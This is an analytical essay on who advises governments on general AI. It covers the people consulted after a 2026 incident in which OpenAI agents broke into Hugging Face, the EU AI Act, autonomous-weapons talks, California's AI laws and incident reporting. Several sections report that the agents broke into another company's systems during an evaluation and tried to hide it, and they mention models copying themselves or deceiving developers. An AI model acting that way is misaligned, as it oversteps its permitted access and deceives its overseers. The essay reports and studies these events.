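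In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing two unnamed sources, reported that some staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Their reported objection was to his associations, not his knowledge of AI. A few years spent on medical devices might have reassured them, because colleagues outside the movement could then have vouched for him. That is a better argument for domain work than most of those its supporters give, though it relies on anonymous accounts and Christiano got the job anyway.

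Policy fellows needed no public reputation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from the charity Open Philanthropy, has placed people with technical or policy training in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows were working for legislators who were writing AI bills, and it quoted critics who thought the arrangement gave too much weight to a billionaire's favourite concerns. Fellows get to work inside the offices that make policy, while Cummings worked for about 20 years before she got a similar position at the road safety agency. But they have far less authority than she did, since they draft what a senator wants and can't easily contradict the senator in public.

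### The trouble with picking famous cases

Like the insiders' testimony behind the career advice, these histories leave out people who tried the same route and failed. If five driverless-car engineers end up advising ministers on general AI, we can't tell from their biographies whether ten engineers tried or 500, and so whether the success rate was 50% or 1%.

A second problem is that some of these experts were already prominent. Cummings had flown fighter jets and run research on military drones before she advised anyone on driverless cars, and Harris was known for a film. It is hard to tell whether the Senate wanted to hear from them because of the application or because of their reputations. Timing matters too. Harris and Buolamwini met Biden seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when officials were eager to hear from people who could explain AI. In 2017, the same two people might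 have waited years for an invitation.

Starting from an event and looking at who was called in avoids part of this difficulty, because the cases are not chosen for their success. The events of 2026 make this possible, and they test Richard Ngo's prediction that governments would panic and turn to people who had already spent years on the problem.

### Whom OpenAI let in

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Feakins and colleagues were replying to Greenblatt's criticism of safety cases. Cotra was previously known for forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. All three built their reputations on general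 AI rather than a narrow application.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions, but its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft, and the three made some changes of emphasis and tone as a result. They said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

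These terms make the invitation weaker evidence of trust. OpenAI chose its investigators and the questions they could ask, and METR had already tested its models, so the company was inviting people it already knew. The invitation fits the earlier point about contacts as well as it fits Ngo's point about expertise. The field is also small, and METR began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

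A commenter on LessWrong, under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. METR has since asked for much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to interview staff, reconstruct incidents from complete transcripts and run the models themselves. For deeper work, they might remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

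An accident investigator from the transport board would know how to do the interviews and the reconstruction, but not the experiments on training data. A joint team would have made sense in July, but OpenAI admitted only AI specialists.

### Whom Congress asked

Congress showed no obvious sign of panic after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that in early September, about seven weeks after the disclosure, the Senate was still in recess and politicians were busy with other things. The first formal step was to question OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions on 9 September, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). A third senator, Chris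 Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies, which already handled hacking, the information they would need to assess its models (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*).

Senator Bernie Sanders then invited members of both parties to a private briefing by outside experts on 16 September. The announced speakers were Hinton, Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Almost everyone who attended was a Democrat. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, relying on NBC News, names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican there (*'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"*, 2026).

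In February, five months before the break-in, Sanders visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, as Transformer reports. By early September he had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. This is quite good evidence that being in place early helps, but the people in place specialised in superintelligence. It also supports the theory that advisers mostly help politicians who already agree with them, since Sanders had spent his career opposing the power of billionaires.

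Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names five witnesses. Three came from organisations that study advanced AI:

- Chris Painter, METR's president, described what the agents had done and tried to hide.
- Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and he asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development.
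- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, talked about companies putting AI in charge of building the next AI.

The other two had expertise in older fields. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained how negligence and product liability might apply, and proposed strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker and tried thousands of passwords, but failed because the utility had changed the default ones. Gaudette thought AI was making attacks faster and easier to attempt, but not necessarily creating new kinds.

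Gaudette is the best example from 2026 of a domain expert being useful in a crisis about general models. He was relevant because the crisis involved hacking, and he kept to what he knew. He warned that many small utilities lack the staff to watch their networks, and Congress could act on that warning without any view about superintelligence. But his field is the security of pumps and power stations, not a narrow use of AI. Nobody on Liu's list had made a reputation in driverless cars, face recognition, medical scans or recommender systems.

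The witnesses at a House hearing on AI security on 4 June, before the break-in, give a rough baseline. They included an executive from Google's threat intelligence unit, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the chief executive of a security company (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). By September the balance had moved from industry towards independent researchers. But a different committee chose the September witnesses and the subject was narrower, so the break-in may explain only part of the change.

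Some of the advice influenced what senators said. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. Hawley's favourite idea, that AI companies should pay for damage like any other manufacturer, came from ordinary product law and did not depend on AI expertise. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

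### Whom the White House asked

The White House turned mainly to its own officials and to the companies. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry (AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026), although he helped set up a cybersecurity practice at his law firm (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a lawyer. Kupor came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

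The fourth leader, Emil Michael of the defence department, is the only one with a connection to driverless cars. He was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes, while the company was starting its driverless programme. His job was commercial, so counting him as a success for the domain route would be a stretch.

Trump was also still taking advice from David Sacks, an investor who had previously overseen AI policy for him, and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, AFP reports. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax". The president therefore did not share the panic that Ngo's prediction requires, and a government that isn't frightened has little reason to look for new advisers. The force did tell AI companies to report incidents when it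 started work in mid-October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Trump's announcement said it would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list did not include researchers, though some work for public interest groups.

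Ngo's prediction thus did fairly well in Congress and badly at the White House. As he expected, politicians who wanted outside help mostly chose people who had studied the dangers of general AI for years. The credibility argument depends on officials also calling on specialists in narrow applications, and there is hardly any sign of that. A crash involving a fleet of driverless cars would no doubt have led to a different list of witnesses.

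On 3 December members of the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on safety in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditing whether a company follows its own safety procedures is familiar work for people from aviation, medicine or the car industry, so this may be the best opening domain experts have had, though the companies will choose whom to hire. Judging whether the procedures would work against a capable agent requires somebody who knows the models.

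## Laws on single applications as precedents for general AI

After the 2026 break-in, Congress and the White House consulted few specialists in narrow applications. But work on such applications can also affect general AI through the law. Legislators can reuse a rule written for one application, and a campaign can create a coalition that later defends other AI laws. Both can happen even if nobody involved gains credibility.

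### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

In 2020, campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, which wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued that governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI and set a precedent for it. Countries may race to build either technology because each fears coming second, and a race leaves little time for safety. The danger in both cases comes first from unreliable systems and later from effective ones. Much of the work is secret, and it is unclear who is responsible when a machine does something its owner would have forbidden.

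Weapons also seemed the easiest place to begin because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies had a strong interest in them. Bodies that write AI principles, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions so that their members can agree. They therefore get no practice with the disputes that would matter most in a race for AGI.

The campaigners also saw a technical similarity between autonomous weapons and AGI, in that humans might lose control of either. A commander wants to know exactly how a weapon will behave, but an enemy who can predict its behavior can exploit it. Engineers therefore have a reason to make weapons less predictable, and two opposing systems might escalate a fight before any human could intervene.

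One critic replied that a ban would set the wrong precedent, because the world will need to develop AGI safely and banning autonomous weapons would remove a chance to practise building dangerous systems responsibly. The campaigners answered that they wanted to prohibit only some classes, mainly weapons that target people, and would still allow missile defences. Countries would still have to decide which choices a machine may make. That answers the objection to a total ban, but a treaty that defines where machines may not kill would still teach engineers little about making a permitted system safe.

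Another critic saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from attempts to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. The campaigners agreed that their work would then matter less and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. They wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

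By 2026 private companies were building the most capable general models, so this objection looks stronger than it did. It isn't decisive, because an arms treaty can reach private companies if governments agree to police them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by opening commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. The campaigners preferred to compare their treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. That convention is a discouraging model for AGI, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

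Critics also doubted that anyone could define a workable legal limit. For example, if the law requires a human to approve each attack, an officer could comply by pressing "confirm" every time without understanding why the machine recommended the attack, which would make nobody safer. One critic thought campaigners should have written a workable proposal before they started. The campaigners replied that good ideas had emerged once they brought experts together, but they didn't say what those ideas were.

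The campaigners also had reasons unrelated to AGI for wanting a treaty. They estimated that small armed drones might cost $100 each to make and another $100 to deliver. If half of them succeeded, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A critic answered that drones that cheap could fly only about 100 metres and that most people are indoors at any given time. If the campaigners were roughly right, a treaty would be worth having even if diplomats learned nothing about AGI from it.

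### What the UN talks had produced by late 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair summarised the report at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as such a weapon, says that existing humanitarian law applies, and requires "control and human judgement" over the weapons' use. It also covers risk reduction throughout a weapon's life and responsibility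 for what the weapon does.

Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. This fits the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' document list, which includes a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep weapons under human control.

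Turkey accepted the text but said, in another United Nations transcript, that the words about control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Countries that accepted the phrase therefore openly disagreed about what it requires.

Before the full conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Around 100 countries backed the move, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming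 to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The Los Angeles Times reports that Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

States could also negotiate through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in one of the Assembly's committees, A News reports. In 2017, a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined. A similar treaty on AGI would achieve little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

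The weapons talks have therefore given diplomats practice, but they have not yet set a binding precedent. Diplomats have learned that countries with a lead in a military technology will use a consensus rule to protect that lead, and they should expect the same in talks on AGI. The talks have also produced an agreed description of the weapons and a group of officials who understand the subject.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for donors, argues that a formal ban is not the most tractable option. It recommends that the states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps two at a time, first agree on confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information that make an accidental war less likely. This approach might be a better precedent for AGI than a ban, since few countries can build frontier models.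 But such measures are often voluntary, and a government that got used to them might resist stricter ones.

### How general-purpose models got into the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI and grew to cover general-purpose models. In a 2020 conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Moës predicted that the first AI law to pass would "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". The European Commission proposed that first law in April 2021.

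The proposal sorted AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices outright and listed high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking and border control. Companies that supplied AI for the high-risk uses would have to manage its risks, keep records and let a human stop it. A model with no fixed purpose was hard to classify this way, because its developer could say that customers chose what to do with it.

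National governments changed this in stages. A draft from late 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to say that the law would not automatically cover them. In December 2022, the governments agreed that many of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. This agreement came less than a week after ChatGPT's release, but they had negotiated most of the text before then.

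In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and wrote separate duties for the large models underlying such products. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December compromise kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

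The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, where Moës worked, had pressed since 2021 for general-purpose systems to be included. In 2023 Gebru and other critics of present-day AI joined them. Google and Microsoft had argued that the duties should fall mainly on businesses that put a model to a risky use.

Some of these people and groups had standing from earlier debates, but none is a clear example of a domain expert who gained influence over policy on general models. Moës was already working in Brussels before the Commission's proposal, but his standing came from work on AI policy in general. Gebru's standing came only partly from her work on face analysis. The Future of Life Institute was known for its campaign on weapons, but it had been worried about AGI from the beginning. ChatGPT probably influenced Parliament more than any of them did.

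The governments' 2022 plan would have applied the safety requirements for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems, almost exactly as Moës had hoped. The final law instead has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the requirement that a human be able to stop the system remained among the rules for high-risk uses. So the law on narrow uses gave lawmakers a bill to amend and officials to enforce it, but lawmakers had to write most of the duties on models from scratch.

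The added chapter took effect before much of the original law. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, but models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties, around which the Commission had built its proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

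### Children, musicians and the 2025 moratorium vote

In the United States, narrow issues helped general AI laws mainly by creating a coalition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including laws on frontier models as well as those on deepfakes and chatbots.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had two narrow concerns. She had worked for years on children's safety online, and her state, which has a large music industry, had passed a law in 2024 to protect artists from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate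 burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use this condition to defeat almost any law, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The moratorium failed partly because of concern for children and musicians, and partly because many governors and attorneys general had objected to losing power over their own states' laws. But Blackburn changed her mind at the decisive moment, and her reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk.

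This is good evidence for Casper's claim that work on present-day harms can win allies. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced the frontier law it adopted three months later. The allies helped even though nobody had persuaded them to worry about extinction, and child-safety experts didn't have to become authorities on frontier models.

The coalition depends on both groups facing the same threat, though. Blackburn did not oppose a federal override in principle, but wanted Congress to pass protections for children first. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a draft federal law that would override many of them but leave state child-safety laws in place. Such an exception gives child-safety campaigners much less reason to defend a law on frontier models. They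 might do so anyway if the two groups became real allies during the few weeks they shared an opponent.

### California's chatbot and frontier laws

In 2025, California enacted a law on general AI and a law on a single application. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, on 29 September and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October. Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to for company or emotional support.

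The chatbot law and the frontier law had different authors and largely separate campaigns. State senator Steve Padilla wrote the chatbot law. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, was among its best-known supporters. Scott Wiener wrote the frontier law, and its three sponsors were Encode, which had started out working on bail algorithms, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

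The two laws are similar only in outline. Both require companies to publish how they deal with certain dangers and to send reports to a state office. The chatbot law requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, if the company knows those users are minors. The frontier law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report concerns.

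The laws also differ in what they cover and who can enforce them. The chatbot law covers products based on how they interact with users, while the frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of use, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Someone harmed by a violation of the chatbot law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can seek the frontier law's penalties of up to $1 million.

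Neither law was much of a precedent for the other. The frontier law developed from the vetoed SB 1047 and from an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. That report recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, citing such systems in other industries. The frontier law therefore borrowed from long-established safety practice in narrower fields, not from the chatbot campaign.

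The chatbot law may still reach general-purpose models directly. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, and it excludes programs used only for tasks such as customer service. A general assistant that many people confide in could fit that definition even if its developer never marketed it as a companion. A campaign to protect lonely teenagers could therefore change how a frontier company runs its main product.

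### Crash reports and incident reports

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a legal tool used first in narrower fields and then applied to general AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, where Cummings later advised, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency relaxed the order in 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash.

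California's frontier law and a code of practice under the EU AI Act set up similar systems for general models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

| | US crash order | California frontier law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash soon after the system was in use | Short list, including injury from loss of control and some deception of the developer | Death, serious harm, serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure |
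| Deadline | Five days if serious; monthly for many lesser crashes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Road safety agency | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | EU AI Office |
| Use | Investigations, recalls and public data | Confidential review and anonymised yearly summaries | Supervision of the developer |

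Reporting rules for frontier AI give companies much more discretion over what to report than crash-reporting rules for cars do. Two engineers who disagree about why a car crashed will still agree that it did. A frontier AI developer has to judge whether a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe, and the developer has a reason to decide that it did not.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it does not obviously meet California's triggers for physical harm. California's deception trigger excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, but OpenAI hadn't designed it to test whether they would deceive the company, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. The EU code fits the event better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, though lawyers might still dispute whether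 it applies to models in internal testing.

Reporting rules also depend on the regulator's ability to check the reports. In October 2023 a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. The company recalled its fleet's software, later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. The crash happened on a public street, with witnesses and video. If a model misbehaves on a company's own computers, employees may be the only witnesses, so California's whistleblower protections matter more in such cases than they would for car crashes.

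Even if companies report crashes honestly, the number of reports doesn't show whose fleet is safer, because the order does not collect the number of miles each fleet drives. A company with 20 reports may have driven five times as far as a company with ten. Likewise, a regulator can learn little from a count of AI incidents without knowing how many tasks the models performed and how hard each company looked for problems.

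EU deadlines for reporting serious incidents have spread from medical devices to general-purpose AI models. European law on medical devices generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten days for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act uses the same three numbers for high-risk uses, and its two-day deadline covers disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice uses them again for general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Drafters almost certainly copied the numbers each time, much as Moës expected.

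Narrow safety work did affect general AI here, but the people who chose those numbers for pacemakers and scanners have no special standing in AI policy. Reusing the numbers also doesn't show that they are right. Two days may be reasonable for a faulty batch of implants but too long for a model that is copying itself to other computers.

### What narrow laws can cost

Critics of the 2020 weapons campaign worried that it would use up governments' and companies' goodwill toward global AI rules. If diplomats spend years on a treaty that fails, they may have less patience for the next proposal. The campaigners doubted that goodwill runs out this way and thought each agreement makes the next one easier. They admitted that politics might instead work like lawmaking, where a party has a limited amount of influence.

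The evidence so far is mixed on whether work on narrow applications draws attention away from general AI. Fourteen years of weapons talks have taken much of the time of people who could have worked on something else. But California's legislature passed its frontier and chatbot bills in the same session, and the EU negotiated rules on general-purpose models as part of a law on particular uses. Survey experiments can test whether one danger distracts people from another, but not whether the two compete for committee time, which is limited even for legislators who worry about both.

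A wasted opportunity to legislate matters less if another comes soon. Brown's estimate of five to ten years between rounds now looks too long for AI. The EU amended its AI Act within two years of when it entered into force, and California's governor signed a frontier AI law a year after vetoing an earlier bill. A narrow law passed today therefore probably won't delay further legislation by a decade. For the same reason, campaigners can't count on a good safety clause to last.

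One critic was more concerned that people worried about AGI would lose legislators' trust if they campaigned for a bad weapons law, which would make it harder to pass the laws they most wanted. This is the credibility argument in reverse. The campaigners replied that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons in any case, so the choice is between better and worse policies. That is true, but anyone who supports a worse policy could still lose legislators' trust.

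Definitions can also do harm if they stay in use after the problem they were written for has passed. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The wording doesn't name any technique, so it won't go out of date when engineers change their methods. But it would probably leave out a general-purpose model that recommends targets to an officer who approves them all. A government that based AGI rules on this definition would regulate the moment of attack, while the AI might have its greatest influence on the plans made beforehand.

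The EU had to replace the Commission's first definition of an AI system, which relied on a list of techniques. The computing thresholds in its law and California's could also go out of date if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law and classify a model below it as a systemic risk. Car regulations rarely need this flexibility, because a car doesn't gain new abilities after it passes a crash test.

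## Counts, surveys and experiments on who is consulted and believed

A rule written for one application can come to cover general AI without improving anyone's reputation. Whether a reputation earned on narrow applications carries over to broader AI policy is a separate question, and studying famous careers can't settle it because that leaves out the people who tried and failed. Counts of witnesses, maps of who works with whom and experiments on public opinion avoid some of that problem. None of them measures credibility directly, though some come closer than others.

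### Who testifies and who lobbies

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses to see who was included and who was left out, and found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

That count records whom the witnesses represented, but not how many had made their names in one application. An engineer who had spent ten years on recommender systems and one who trained general models would both count as industry. Two of the six hearings also dealt with fairly specific subjects, the future of journalism and election deepfakes, and an expert invited to one of those might never have been asked about AI in general. To test the credibility argument, a count would have to record what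 each witness was already known for and the subject of the hearing.

A count of witnesses would also need to cover more than one hearing. None of the five named witnesses at the Senate hearing of September 2026 was a specialist in a narrow application. But if committees drew witnesses at random from a large pool, zero out of five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pool in which as many as 45% were such specialists. Zero out of 21 would lower that limit to 13%. Committees don't draw witnesses at random, so even a larger count would mostly reflect how chairs choose them.

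A count of who is consulted can depend on how people are classified. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted only three researchers, ethicists or advocates among the attendees at Chuck Schumer's 2023 AI forum: Tristan Harris, Deborah Raji (who co-wrote the review of the Uber and Watson failures) and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Classifying Clark as a company executive would reduce the count to two.

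Raji suspected that many people in government wrongly assumed that academics and advocacy groups knew less about the technology. Leach cites a related argument that industry gains too much influence when officials believe only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it. If so, officials might listen to a car engineer because she works for a large technology company, and stop listening when she leaves.

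Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that 2,136 people lobbied on AI in 2023 for clients in 17 industries, and that only 20% of them represented the technology industry. By contrast, most of Leach's witnesses spoke for technology companies. The two findings are compatible because a company can hire a lobbyist whenever it likes, but a committee chooses its witnesses. A hospital group's lobbyist is also unlikely to be an expert on software that reads scans.

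Using organisations' public websites, one campaigner counted fewer than 60 full-time advocates for AI governance in the United States, against about 200 researchers. He judged roles quickly from job titles, but the gap is large. He also warned that if politicians see an organisation as a mainstream think tank that happens to cover AI, they have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency. A car-safety expert who occasionally mentions general AI has the same problem.

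In 2023 Congress seemed interested in what domain experts know. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reported that witnesses routinely urged lawmakers to base AI regulation on the technology's riskiest uses, such as medical diagnosis or the review of asylum applications. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, used an AI model to sort the topics of testimony at 28 hearings that year. According to its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), lawmakers began the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it favouring regulation sector by sector. The group has an interest in how Congress regulates its industry, and a count of topics can't show who persuaded whom. Even if the shift was real, it would have created demand for experts on hospitals and cars only as advisers on those subjects.

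Membership of an expert panel is hard to interpret for a similar reason. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel gives only technical feedback. If a government nominated a specialist in medical imaging, her seat would show that the government trusted her, but not why. She might have been chosen for her work on scans, for her university post or because an official knew her.

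### Links between safety and ethics researchers

An expert who moves from one application to general AI needs to know people who already work on it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They use "safety" for work on control, deception and existential risk, and "ethics" for work on bias and other present harms.

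The study started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and safety of AI. It kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with only safety terms were labeled pure safety, those with only ethics terms were labeled pure ethics, and the 609 with both were labeled mixed. Each author was labeled according to the combined scores of their papers.

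Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field. Of all links, about 47% joined two safety researchers and 36% joined two ethics researchers. The other 17% crossed between the fields, compared with about 49% if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

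Just over half of the 4,564 authors were classed as mixed because at least one of their papers used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side, because the published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit together exactly if every counted link has a safety author or an ethics author at each end. This limits the result, since the mixed authors have at least some experience of both subjects and are therefore the most interesting ones for the credibility argument.

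Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of brokers. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the links alone, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with a great many others. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to 13.2%, but with shuffled labels it fell similarly, to 14.1%.

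The share of pairs that can reach each other at all is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The difference is real but smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" would suggest.

They think the split has spread to policy, and their example is the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which they say largely neglects bias. That edition did cover bias, though the 2026 edition set it aside.

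Joint papers are only one kind of contact. Two people who advise the same senator may never publish together, and the study leaves out journals, company reports and preprints. An auditor of face recognition would probably appear on the ethics side, but a driverless-car engineer might not appear at all, because none of the twelve conferences is about robotics or vehicles. The study is still useful to her because it found that contacts in one part of AI research don't automatically bring contacts in another, so she would have to make them herself.

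### The dispute over distraction

If concern about one danger reduces concern about another, an expert who draws attention to car crashes may be taking it away from AGI. Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford made it in 2016. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute it.

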